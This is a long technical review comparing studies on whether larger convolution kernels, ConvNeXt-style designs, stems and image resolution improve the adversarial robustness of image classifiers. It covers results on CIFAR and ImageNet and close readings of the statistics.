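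By default, Huang and colleagues train with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack changes the network's predictions. They train for 100 epochs, with ten PGD steps on the CIFAR sets and seven on Tiny-ImageNet. The four test attacks are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, a single gradient step), 20-step PGD, the 40-step Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, all at ε = 8/255.

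They conclude that a larger kernel does not necessarily make the network more robust. They plot the results as heat maps without the individual values, but the labels on the colour scales show roughly how much the 64 networks differ.

| Robust accuracy, range of colour scale | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.5–59.0% | 51.5–55.0% | 48.5–52.0% | 47.0–50.5% |
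| CIFAR-100 | 29.0–31.0% | 27.0–29.0% | 24.0–25.5% | 23.0–24.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0–20.0% | 16.5–18.5% | 13.5–16.0% | 12.0–14.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best and worst networks are about 3.5 points apart. Repeated runs of comparable networks in the same study have standard deviations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the best and worst of 64 equally good networks would be about 0.5 to 1.5 points apart. Kernel size therefore probably makes some difference, but not one that consistently favours larger kernels, and some of the larger ones may well do harm.

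The networks with wider kernels also had many more parameters. Nearly all the weights in a standard wide residual network are in its k×k layers, so using 9×9 kernels throughout instead of 3×3 gives it almost nine times as many. WRN-28-10, a common baseline, would grow from 36.5 million parameters to about 326 million. Widening the kernels in only the last stage, which has three quarters of the weights, would bring it to about 258 million. Extra capacity generally helps under adversarial training, so the networks with wider kernels had an advantage, but they still showed no general gain.

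This strengthens the negative result only a little, because extra capacity seems to add little robustness in this setting. With the same training, Huang and colleagues measured an AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 51.66% for WRN-28-10 and 52.80% for WRN-70-16, which has seven times the parameters. When they varied depth and width across 855 networks, they found no substantial correlation between either one and robustness. The wide kernels' extra capacity may have added only about one percentage point of accuracy.

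Overfitting could also have hidden a benefit of larger kernels. Each CIFAR dataset has 50,000 training images, and a network with several times the usual number of weights can fit them closely without becoming more robust on new images. Comparing kernel sizes at equal parameter count would reduce this problem, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

The 64 combinations could also show whether padding is the cause. If it is, 9×9 kernels should do better in the first stage, where 87% of their weights fall on CIFAR-10 content rather than padding, than in the last, where 52% do. Huang and colleagues do not discuss the stages separately, so this prediction remains untested.

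These results, together with the 4.2 points that the plain ResNet-50 gained from 7×7 kernels on ImageNet, fit the idea that wide kernels need large images. But the two studies also differ in block type, training method and ε.

### Upsampled images

To find out whether small images were the reason, Huang and colleagues enlarged the images to 64, 96 and 128 pixels and repeated the test with one kernel size throughout the network. At 128 pixels, larger kernels began to help noticeably, especially on Tiny-ImageNet. But robust accuracy was consistently lower with the enlarged images than with the smaller ones. The axis for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 starts at 38%, compared with 47% in the original heat map, so the worst networks probably lost close to ten points. Huang and colleagues conclude that 3×3 remains the preferred size.

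That is a sensible choice for small images, but the experiment is weak evidence about large photographs, because upsampling adds pixels without adding detail. The simplest method copies each pixel, so going from 32 to 128 pixels per side turns each original pixel into a 4×4 block of identical values. At a quarter of its positions, a 3×3 kernel then lies inside one block and covers nine copies of the same pixel. A 9×9 kernel always spans exactly three blocks along each axis, the same area that a 3×3 kernel covers on the original image. Smoother methods fill the gaps with averages of neighbouring pixels, which add no new information either.

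A wide kernel on an upsampled image may therefore just cover as much of the image as a smaller kernel did before upsampling. That would explain why wide kernels help at 128 pixels and why the results there are still worse than on the original images.

However, Huang and colleagues also gave the first block a stride of 2 for images above 64 pixels. At 128 pixels, the three stages therefore produce maps 64, 32 and 16 positions wide, the same as for 64-pixel images without the extra stride. Nearly all the layers work on maps of the same size in both cases, yet wide kernels helped noticeably only at 128 pixels, so map size cannot be the whole explanation. The difference more likely comes from the layers before the reduction, because they process the larger image.

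Huang and colleagues do not specify whether the attack acts on the original image or the enlarged one. If it acts on the enlarged image, the attacker can change 49,152 colour values instead of 3,072, each by up to ε, and can draw fine patterns inside a block that should be uniform. This extra freedom could explain part of the loss on upsampled images. If the attack acts on the original image, upsampling is just the first layer of the network and gives the attacker no extra freedom.

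### Larger feature maps with the same kernels

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, report that upsampling improves robustness. They start from a theoretical argument about the end of the network, where average pooling reduces each H×W feature map to one number. Suppose that random noise in the image changes each entry of the map independently, by an amount between a and b that is zero on average. The probability that the pooled value changes by γ or more is then at most

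$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right).$$

The bound falls as the map grows, because independent changes tend to cancel when they are averaged.

This is a weak argument for robustness to attacks. An attacker picks the perturbation so that its effects add up instead of tending to cancel as independent noise would. Upsampling also produces nearly identical neighbouring entries, so averaging them cancels little of the perturbation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real networks rarely satisfy the independence assumption and rely on experiments to show that larger maps help anyway.

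Most of those experiments change the strides of a ResNet-18 with 3×3 kernels, which enlarges the feature maps without changing the image. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with TRADES and 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Strides of the four stages | Final map | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 2×2 | 78.53% | 49.05% |
| 1-2-2-2 (standard) | 4×4 | 82.56% | 53.50% |
| 1-1-2-2 | 8×8 | 84.13% | 55.37% |
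| 1-1-1-2 | 16×16 | 82.65% | 54.96% |

Under AutoAttack, the change from 4×4 to 8×8 raised robust accuracy from 49.71% to 51.24%. Over five runs, the improvement was statistically significant for nearly all the training methods Xu and colleagues tried. The change adds no parameters but roughly triples the computation, because most layers run at four times as many positions.

Upsampling the image to twice its size worked about as well, but tripling it gave almost no benefit. For this comparison, Xu and colleagues measured the share of images whose predicted class, right or wrong, stayed the same under attack. The share was 55.67% for the standard network, 57.11% when they doubled the image by copying pixels, and 55.71% when they tripled it.

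The contradiction with Huang and colleagues is smaller than it looks because the two studies start from different networks. The standard ResNet-18 shrinks a CIFAR-10 image to 4×4, where only 69% of a 3×3 kernel's weights fall on content, so even a kernel this small is large for the feature map. The network of Huang and colleagues already ends at 8×8, the best size in the table, and Xu and colleagues describe the strides of wide residual networks as optimal. Upsampling therefore brings the final feature map of a ResNet-18 closer to the best size, but makes that of a wide residual network too large.

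The attack may also differ. One of the upsampling methods Xu and colleagues tested is a network layer with learned weights, so their attacker presumably changes the original 32×32 image.

In a small test of kernel size, Xu and colleagues found that moving from the standard strides to 1-1-2-2 raised robust accuracy by 1.2 points with 2×2 kernels, from 53.59% to 54.83%. The gain was 1.9 points with 3×3 kernels and 2.5 points with 4×4 kernels, from 52.97% to 55.44%. The 4×4 kernels were the worst of the three with the standard strides, which produce smaller maps, and marginally the best with 1-1-2-2, which produces larger ones. We would expect this if kernels are large or small only relative to the map. However, the differences between kernel sizes are at most 0.6 points, and the standard error at this accuracy on 10,000 test images is about 0.5 points, so the pattern could be chance.

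### More detail instead of more pixels

Xu and colleagues separated the effects of image detail and feature map size on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-18 on the images at 128 pixels and again after reducing them to 64. With strides 2-2-2-2, robust accuracy was 47.13% at 128 pixels and 40.00% at 64. Changing the strides to 1-2-2-2 made the maps from the 64-pixel images as large as those from the 128-pixel images and raised robust accuracy to 42.27%. Larger maps therefore account for 2.3 points of the 7.1-point gap. The remaining 4.9 points come from the greater detail in the 128-pixel images, even though those images give an attacker four times as many values to change.

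At 128 pixels, enlarging the feature maps further with strides 1-2-2-2 no longer helped, and robust accuracy fell to 46.85%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the receptive field, which grows more slowly when the network downsamples later. They did not vary kernel size on these images, though wider kernels would be an obvious remedy.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, changed the resolution only at test time. They adversarially trained ConvNeXts and vision transformers (which process image patches with attention instead of convolution) on 224-pixel images at ε = 4/255, then tested them at resolutions from 192 pixels upwards. The table gives the results for their large ConvNeXt under AutoAttack.

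| Test resolution | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 (training) | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

This surprised Singh and colleagues, because more pixels at a fixed ε make the attacker stronger. The attacker can change 65% more values in a 288-pixel image than in a 224-pixel one. But the network also classifies larger images better, and at ε = 4/255 this outweighs the attacker's advantage up to 256 or 288 pixels. At 8/255 the attacker gains more from each added pixel, and robust accuracy is already lower at 288 pixels than at 224.

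The 1.2-point improvement is not large for a test on 5,000 images. But all eight networks that Singh and colleagues tested improved at their best resolution, by 0.2 to 2.2 points. Choosing the best resolution for each network slightly inflates the gains.

The main difference from the upsampling test is that testing at 256 or 288 pixels keeps detail that the usual resizing discards, since most ImageNet photographs are larger than 224 pixels. The increase is also smaller, at most 29% per side for the best resolutions, while Huang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images two- to fourfold.

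The result gives little evidence that wide kernels themselves help. At 256 pixels, ConvNeXt's last map grows from 7×7 to 8×8, and the share of a 7×7 kernel's weights that fall on the map rather than on padding rises only from 57% to 62%. Vision transformers also improved, by up to 1.2 points, although they have no sliding kernels after the stem. Higher resolution evidently helps for reasons unrelated to the ratio of kernel size to map size.

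### The extent that networks learn

Kernel size can be learned during training rather than fixed in advance. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *As large as it gets*, built networks whose kernels can be as large as the feature map. A small auxiliary network generates each kernel as a set of frequencies, so the number of parameters hardly depends on the kernel's size. After training, they converted the kernels to ordinary grids of weights and measured how much of each kernel's total weight lay within small squares around its centre. They trained only on unaltered images, so the results show which kernel sizes are useful for accuracy on such images.

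On ImageNet, most kernels were not much larger than 9×9. In the first stage of ResNet-50, where kernels could be 56 positions wide, simple 5×5 or 7×7 shapes explained most of the variation between kernels. In the later stages, mostly 1×1 shapes did. A minority of kernels grew much larger, including some in MobileNet-v2 that spanned at least 56 positions of a 112-position map. Grabinski's (2025) dissertation, *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, describes 9×9 as the predominant learned size on ImageNet, but the more detailed results suggest that 9×9 is closer to an upper limit for most kernels than a typical size.

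On CIFAR-10, the learned kernels in ResNets barely exceeded 5×5. In ResNet-18, the main shapes in the first and last stages stayed within 3×3, while about 19% of the kernels in the second stage were larger, mostly 7×7. Relative to the feature map, kernel sizes on the two datasets are closer than the raw sizes suggest. A 7×7 kernel spans an eighth of the width of a 56-position map, and a 3×3 kernel spans just under a fifth of the width of the 16-position map in the first stage of the CIFAR-10 network.

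The accuracy figures also suggest that the useful kernel extent is somewhat above 3×3. A ResNet-50 with 3×3 depthwise kernels reached 77.76% on ImageNet, and the version with learned extents reached 79.65% with only 2% more parameters. ConvNeXt-T, which already has 7×7 kernels, did worse with learned extents, scoring 81.83% against 82.52% for the standard version.

Padding cannot explain why the kernels on small maps stayed small. Grabinski and colleagues use circular convolution, in which a kernel that runs off one edge of the map continues at the opposite edge. The networks could therefore have used wide kernels on CIFAR-10 without wasting weights on zeros, but they still learned mostly narrow ones.

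## Depthwise kernels and ConvNeXt-style networks

Some of the most robust ImageNet networks are adversarially trained ConvNeXts, which have 7×7 depthwise kernels in every block. These kernels add so few parameters that extra capacity cannot explain the robustness, whereas it could with large dense kernels. But ConvNeXts also differ from ResNets in many other ways, some of which probably affect robustness more than the kernels do. Their robustness is therefore weak evidence that large kernels help.

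### How a ConvNeXt differs from a ResNet

A ConvNeXt block starts with a 7×7 depthwise convolution. Layer normalisation then rescales the values at each position, and a 1×1 layer expands the C channels to 4C. After an activation function called GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), a second 1×1 layer reduces the channels to C again. Finally, Layer Scale multiplies each channel by a learned factor that starts close to zero, and the shortcut adds the block's input:

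$$y = x + \lambda \odot W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(K_{7\times7} * x)\big)$$

K stands for the depthwise kernels, W₁ and W₂ for the 1×1 layers and λ for the Layer Scale factors. The table compares ConvNeXt-T with ResNet-50, which is about the same size.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel size in the blocks | 3×3 | 7×7 |
| Type of convolution | dense | depthwise |
| Position of that layer in the block | middle | first |
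| Shape of the block | narrow in the middle | wide in the middle |
| Activation function | ReLU | GELU |
| Activations per block | 3 | 1 |
| Normalisation layers per block | 3 | 1 |
| Type of normalisation | batch | layer |
| Layer Scale | no | yes |
| Stem | 7×7, stride 2, then pooling | 4×4, stride 4 (patchify) |
| Blocks per stage | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 3, 3, 9, 3 |
| Channels between blocks, by stage | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 96, 192, 384, 768 |
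| Downsampling between stages | inside a block | separate layer |

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt in steps

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, converted a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt-T in steps and measured robustness at each step. They trained each intermediate network on unaltered images, then adversarially trained it for 16 epochs with a single-step attack at ε = 4/255. They tested robustness on 1,000 ImageNet images with two of AutoAttack's attacks at the same ε.

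| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% |
| with 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks | 62.0% | 27.5% |
| with GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% |
| with depthwise convolution and more width | 63.0% | 28.5% |
| with patchify stem | 61.4% | 27.4% |
| with patchify stem and depthwise convolution | 63.4% | 29.1% |
| with patchify stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| with patchify stem, GELU and depthwise convolution | 64.6% | 35.0% |
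| + 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks | 66.3% | 35.5% |
| + wide-middle blocks (inverted bottleneck) | 66.0% | 33.3% |
| + fewer activations and normalisations | 64.6% | 31.5% |
| + layer normalisation | 62.6% | 34.0% |
| + separate downsampling layers | 64.1% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 65.2% | 36.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% |

Rows that begin with a plus sign build on the row above. The whole conversion adds 9.8 points, of which the patchify stem and GELU together add 5.3. Used alone, the stem subtracts 0.7 points and GELU adds 1.5. Depthwise convolution adds between 0.4 and 1.7 points, depending on what else the network has.

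Neither the table rows nor the rest of the paper mentions kernel size, so it is unclear when the 7×7 kernels were introduced. They were most likely added in the step from 34.4% to 36.5%. Before that step, the network already has every other listed feature of ConvNeXt except Layer Scale and the early position of the depthwise layer. If so, the 2.1-point gain is the combined effect of the wider kernels, the new position, and any small differences in implementation.

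This is an inference. Liu and colleagues, who designed ConvNeXt, enlarged the kernels immediately after adopting the inverted bottleneck, and Croce and Hein may have included both changes in one row, where robust accuracy fell by 2.2 points. But the later jump to 36.5% would then be hard to explain, because the networks before and after it would be almost the same.

Even on the favourable reading, a 2.1-point difference is too small to establish with 1,000 test images. The same caution applies to most single steps in the table. The 5.3-point difference from the stem and GELU is more reliable.

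The training method also adds some uncertainty. Croce and Hein used a single gradient step without a random start, the method most prone to catastrophic overfitting. None of the short runs collapsed, but a milder form of the problem could have lowered some of the figures.

After the initial training on unaltered images, ConvNeXt-T was only slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 (71.8% versus 70.9%). After adversarial training, ConvNeXt-T kept 58% of its clean accuracy under attack, while ResNet-50 kept 46%. So something in the ConvNeXt design suits adversarial training, and the gain isn't simply due to ConvNeXt being a better classifier.

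Croce and Hein also trained three of the networks for 100 epochs:

| Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 68.9% | 36.7% |
| The same with patchify stem and depthwise convolution | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% |

The middle network presumably still has 3×3 kernels, since the paper describes no change to them. If so, 7.3 of the 9.5 points separating ResNet-50 from ConvNeXt-T come without wider kernels. The remaining changes, including the 7×7 kernels, together add 2.2 points, which could again be due to chance.

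That remainder is a net figure, so the kernels could have contributed more than 2.2 points if other changes did harm, as some appear to have done. In the short runs, robust accuracy fell by four points after the inverted bottleneck was added and activations and normalisations were removed. *RobArch* also found the inverted bottleneck harmful. In *Robust Principles*, reducing the activations in each ResNet-50 block from three to two and then to one lowered average robust accuracy from 30.43% to 29.00% and then 24.84%. ConvNeXt has an inverted bottleneck and fewer activations but is still more robust than ResNet-50, so other parts of its design must compensate. Wide kernels are one candidate, but so are layer normalisation and Layer Scale, which added 2.5 and 1.4 points in the short runs.

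The longer runs also differed in their training attacks. Both the ConvNeXt and the modified ResNet-50 suffered catastrophic overfitting with single-step training, so Croce and Hein used up to two attack steps for the ConvNeXt and up to three for the modified ResNet-50. The stronger attack may have helped the modified ResNet-50 slightly.

### Depthwise convolution at a fixed parameter count

A grouped convolution divides the channels into g groups and computes each output channel from only the input channels in its own group. It is dense when g = 1 and depthwise when each channel has its own group. More groups mean fewer weights, so Peng and colleagues widened the layers to keep their ResNet-50 at about 26 million parameters. All these networks had 3×3 kernels in the blocks, and the robust accuracies are for ten-step PGD at ε = 4/255.

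| Groups | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 2 | 57.31% | 32.09% |
| 4 | 56.28% | 31.52% |
| 8 | 56.54% | 30.07% |
| 16 | 54.83% | 31.03% |
| one per channel (depthwise) | 55.17% | 30.45% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that two groups are best and that robustness gradually declines as the number of groups increases. The decline is uneven, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The depthwise network is 1.6 points less robust than the one with two groups, but no worse than the dense network.

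Croce and Hein's results for depthwise convolution nearly agree with those of Peng and colleagues where the two are comparable. With ReLU and the original stem, depthwise convolution added 0.4 points in Croce and Hein's study and 0.02 in that of Peng and colleagues. Croce and Hein found larger gains, of 1.6 and 1.7 points, only with a patchify stem, a combination that Peng and colleagues did not test.

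Width may also account for some of the difference. Peng and colleagues widened their depthwise network by 19% to 39%, depending on the stage, which brought it to 25.52 million parameters. Croce and Hein widened theirs by 50% to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. If they widened every layer by that much, their network had about 30 million parameters, which would give it a modest advantage.

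The choice of which layers to widen also matters. ResNeXt-50, a standard variant of ResNet-50 with 32 groups, doubles the channels in the 3×3 layers and leaves the channels between blocks unchanged. In the *RobArch* survey, it reached 33.08%, higher than any network in the table above, with 25 million parameters. A network can therefore have many groups and still have good robustness, at least when the saved parameters go into the 3×3 layers.

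The training recipe makes a far larger difference. When Peng and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with Fast-AT, it reached only 21.35% clean accuracy and 10.51% robust accuracy. They attribute this to the optimiser and learning rate, since networks of this type usually need the AdamW optimiser and very small learning rates. Croce and Hein used AdamW and started from a network already trained on unaltered images. With about the same number of adversarial epochs, their ConvNeXt-T reached 37.9% robust accuracy under a somewhat stronger attack. The 10.51% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of 7×7 kernels, and a high score from a well-tuned recipe can be just as misleading about it.

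### The stem as a competing cause

The stem was part of the largest gain in the conversion, so the choice of stem matters. A convolutional stem uses overlapping windows, unlike a patchify stem. *Robust Principles* (Peng et al.) compared several stems on a ResNet-50 trained with Fast-AT.

| Stem | Clean | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 kernel, stride 2, then pooling (original) | 56.05% | 30.59% |
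| 4×4 kernel, stride 4 (patchify) | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 2×2 kernel, stride 2 (patchify) | 56.38% | 31.91% |
| 4×4 kernel, stride 3 | 55.75% | 32.41% |
| 4×4 kernel, stride 2 | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4×4 kernel, stride 1 | 56.72% | 33.20% |
| 7×7 kernel, stride 2, no pooling | 57.08% | 33.08% |

In the last network, downsampling moves from pooling to the first block of the first stage. This change alone adds 2.5 points, with the same kernel size as the original stem. With a 4×4 kernel, reducing the stride from 4 to 1 adds 1.5 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that overlapping windows and gentler downsampling make a stem more robust. Both can be changed without changing the kernel size.

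Singh and colleagues tested the stem on ConvNeXt itself, replacing the 4×4 patchify stem with two 3×3 layers of stride 2, each followed by layer normalisation and GELU. Each output of the new stem covers 7×7 pixels, so neighbouring outputs overlap. They also tested vision transformers and an isotropic ConvNeXt, which keeps the feature map the same size throughout. Both normally start with 16×16 patches, and their convolutional stems have four layers of stride 2. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 under AutoAttack on 5,000 images, with each training change added to those above it.

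| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patchify | ConvNeXt-T, conv. | Isotropic, patchify | Isotropic, conv. | ViT-S, patchify | ViT-S, conv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs from random weights | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + start from a network trained on clean images | 41.6% | 42.2% | 38.9% | 41.8% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 38.5% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
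| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.2% | 45.9% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The convolutional stem helps in every row, by 0.5 to 1.0 points in ConvNeXt-T and by 2.6 to 5.2 points in the transformer. ConvNeXt-T probably gains less partly because its patches are already small. The benefit almost disappears in larger ConvNeXts trained for 50 epochs, where the stem raised ConvNeXt-S from 52.32% to 52.42% and ConvNeXt-B from 54.34% to 54.38%.

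Croce and Hein gained from replacing the ResNet stem, which includes pooling, with a patchify stem, while Singh and colleagues gained from replacing a patchify stem with a convolutional stem that has no pooling. Both findings fit the ordering in *Robust Principles*, where the pooled stem was worst, the patchify stem was in the middle and overlapping convolution without pooling was best.

The choice of stem has a larger effect on robustness to attacks the network did not train against. An ℓ2 attack limits the overall length of the change instead of the change to each value. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the patchify stem raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks from 16.7% to 35.4%. They suggest that separate patches act as a form of dimensionality reduction, which makes the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ threat models more alike.

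This explanation is doubtful. In ResNet-50, the original stem and the patchify stem both produce a 56×56 map, which with 64 channels holds somewhat more values than the input image. Singh and colleagues also raised the ℓ2 robustness of ConvNeXt-T from 38.0% to 48.4% by replacing separate patches with overlapping windows. They leave the cause open.

### Kernel size in the stem

Peng and colleagues also varied the kernel size of the original ResNet-50 stem. Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 was 0.55% with a 3×3 kernel, 0.09% with 5×5, 30.43% with the usual 7×7, and 31.19% with 9×9. They recommend 7×7 and argue that a smaller kernel in an early layer reduces the receptive field.

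The first two results come from training runs that failed, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because the networks overfitted to the single-step attack. They do not establish that small stem kernels are less robust. The 2×2 patchify stem trained normally in the same study, and the convolutional stem in Singh and colleagues' best ConvNeXts consists of 3×3 layers. At most, the failures suggest that a small kernel can make fast training less stable in this design.

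The comparison between 7×7 and 9×9 is more useful. The kernel is dense, but the stem has only three input channels, so the 9×9 version adds just 6,144 weights and about 2% to the computation, which makes this close to an equal-budget test of a single layer. The 9×9 kernel was 0.8 points better at ε = 4/255 and 1.0 points better at 8/255, while clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. These are differences between single runs, and they are about as large as chance could produce. They mildly favour wider kernels in the first layer but don't directly test the depthwise kernels in the blocks.

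### Training and layout in ConvNeXt's results

Singh and colleagues raised the standard ConvNeXt-T from 37.1% to 48.6% by training it better. This gain of 11.5 points is larger than the 9.8 points Croce and Hein obtained by converting ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt. Comparing a recent ConvNeXt with an older ResNet therefore mixes the effect of architecture with a similarly large effect of training.

The results are closer with less advanced training. Singh and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-T (28.6 million parameters) from an earlier study that reached 44.40% after 110 epochs. RobArch-S (26.1 million parameters), which has 3×3 kernels in its blocks, reached 44.12% after the same number of epochs. The 0.28-point difference is well within sampling error, so a network with small kernels can match a ConvNeXt of similar size if its other components suit adversarial training.

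RobArch-S had the advantages of about 40% more computation per image and training with three attack steps instead of one. However, Singh and colleagues did not retrain it with their recipe, so it is not known whether it would improve as much as ConvNeXt-T did.

The isotropic ConvNeXt uses the same kind of block as ConvNeXt-T, with 7×7 depthwise kernels, but its feature map is 14 positions wide in every layer. Each kernel therefore spans half the width of the map, much more than in ConvNeXt-T's first two stages, where the maps are 56 and 28 positions wide. After 300 epochs, the isotropic network was 4.4 points less robust than ConvNeXt-T with patchify stems and 3.6 points less robust with convolutional stems. It has fewer parameters, 22 million against 29 million, but needs almost as much computation. Wide coverage in every block is evidently not enough for high robustness, and gradually reducing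 the feature map seems to matter more.

The isotropic ConvNeXt also resembles a vision transformer, with depthwise convolution in place of attention. An attention layer can combine information from the whole image, while a 7×7 kernel is limited to its window. With patchify stems the two were about equally robust, at 44.2% and 44.0%. With convolutional stems the transformer was more robust, at 48.1% to 45.9%. This could mean that drawing on more of the image helps, but attention also adjusts its weights to each image, which a fixed kernel cannot do. At larger sizes the standard ConvNeXt is still more robust than the transformer. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of training, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.14% and ViT-B 54.66%.

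### ConvNeXt and Swin in 2025 and 2026

The architecture closest to ConvNeXt in robustness is Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and shifts them between layers. One study that Singh and colleagues cite adversarially trained an 88-million-parameter version of each for 300 epochs with three attack steps. The Swin-B reached 56.16% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, and the ConvNeXt-B reached 55.82%. Singh and colleagues' own best ConvNeXt-B reached 56.28%. These differences are too small to show which architecture is more robust.

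The base and large versions of ConvNeXt and Swin have been among the leaders on RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained networks by AutoAttack accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) considered the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models as of February 2025. Seven of them were ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L, Swin-B, Swin-L and three models built on the two large ones.

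*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a Swin-L as the most robust of the 30 ImageNet models, with a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. Part of its score comes from MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking may not include the best current networks.

ConvNeXt did better in a comparison of fine-tuning methods. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets, using two forms of adversarial training. It then tested them on clean images, three types of adversarial attack and common corruptions such as blur and noise. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt-B came first overall. Among networks with 25 to 30 million parameters, ConvNeXt-T had the three best results, ahead of ResNet-50 and several transformers.

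That is a strong result for ConvNeXt as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the kernels. The networks differed in pretraining as well as architecture, and the winning ConvNeXt-B had been pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet. With only five epochs of fine-tuning, or when only the final layer was trainable, networks that had already been adversarially trained did best.

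### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have adversarially trained the same ConvNeXt with 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 and larger depthwise kernels while changing nothing else. This would be the most direct test of the effect of kernel size. The parameter counts would be almost equal, and the short schedule of Croce and Hein would keep the compute moderate. Testing on all 50,000 validation images, with several training runs for each kernel size, could detect differences of less than one percentage point.

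There also appear to be no adversarially trained versions of the networks with the largest depthwise kernels, such as RepLKNet, SLaK and UniRepLKNet. *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024) classes ConvNeXt as a medium-kernel network and reserves the term "large-kernel" for designs like RepLKNet and SLaK. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) attacked a RepLKNet with kernels of up to 31×31, but that network was apparently trained only on ordinary images.

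## Large kernels without adversarial training

Many claims that large kernels resist attacks are based on networks trained only on unaltered images. Researchers call the robust accuracy of such a network its native robustness. Wider kernels can raise it considerably when the attacker may change each colour value by at most one level out of 255, but little or none of the gain remains at the larger perturbation budgets that adversarial training normally targets. In the most direct comparison, the gain also nearly disappears once the network trains on adversarial examples.

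### One network trained both ways

Gavrikov and Keuper varied kernel size as part of a study of padding. They used ResNet-20, a small residual network, with dense 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 or 9×9 kernels. They trained each version on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and again on adversarial images made with a single gradient step at ε = 8/255. The accuracies below are averages over ten random seeds with zero padding, and the parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

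| Kernel size | Parameters | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: AutoAttack, 1/255 | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.27M | 90.26% | 8.52% | 71.84% | 36.88% |
| 5×5 | 0.75M | 90.14% | 17.69% | 73.72% | 37.48% |
| 7×7 | 1.46M | 89.36% | 29.06% | 73.86% | 37.42% |
| 9×9 | 2.41M | 88.22% | 39.18% | 73.51% | 37.49% |

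The paper does not give ε for the AutoAttack scores, but its other results leave little doubt about the two budgets. At 8/255, every network with ordinary training scored below the 10% expected from random guessing, and most scored close to zero, so their AutoAttack scores of up to 39.18% must come from the low budget. The adversarially trained 3×3 network scored 40.22% at 8/255 under APGD-CE, a self-tuning version of PGD and the first attack in AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack score of 36.88% is consistent with that budget.

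The two 9×9 networks have similar scores but very different robustness, because one is tested against changes eight times as large. Gavrikov and Keuper do not report how the adversarially trained networks do at 1/255.

With ordinary training, enlarging the kernels from 3×3 to 9×9 raised accuracy under attack by 30.7 points. Clean accuracy fell by two points, so better classification cannot explain the gain. The share of clean accuracy retained under attack rose from 9% to 44%.

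With adversarial training, the same change adds 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and nearly all of that gain is reached by 5×5. The test used only 1,000 images, so the true gain could easily be zero. The 9×9 network, with nine times the parameters, gained almost two points of clean accuracy but hardly any robustness.

Huang and colleagues found no general benefit from larger kernels in adversarially trained networks, and the results for the adversarially trained ResNet-20s agree with that finding. Gavrikov and Keuper present their result for ordinary training as contrary to it, but the two results come from different kinds of training.

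Padding is a possible confounder, because its width grew with the kernel, from one position on each side to four. The type of padding seems to matter little for the trend. With padding that used the nearest values instead of zeros, AutoAttack accuracy still rose from 4.90% to 36.39% as the kernel grew, and with two other types it rose by 26 and 29 points. Removing the padding from the 3×3 network lowered its accuracy under APGD-CE from 15.23% to 9.80%, so padding may contribute to robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the kernels matter more than the padding, but they never widened either one alone.

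### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss, so they can fail on a network with uninformative gradients even if it has many adversarial examples. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), this effect, known as gradient masking, can be intentional or accidental, and other attacks often still succeed.

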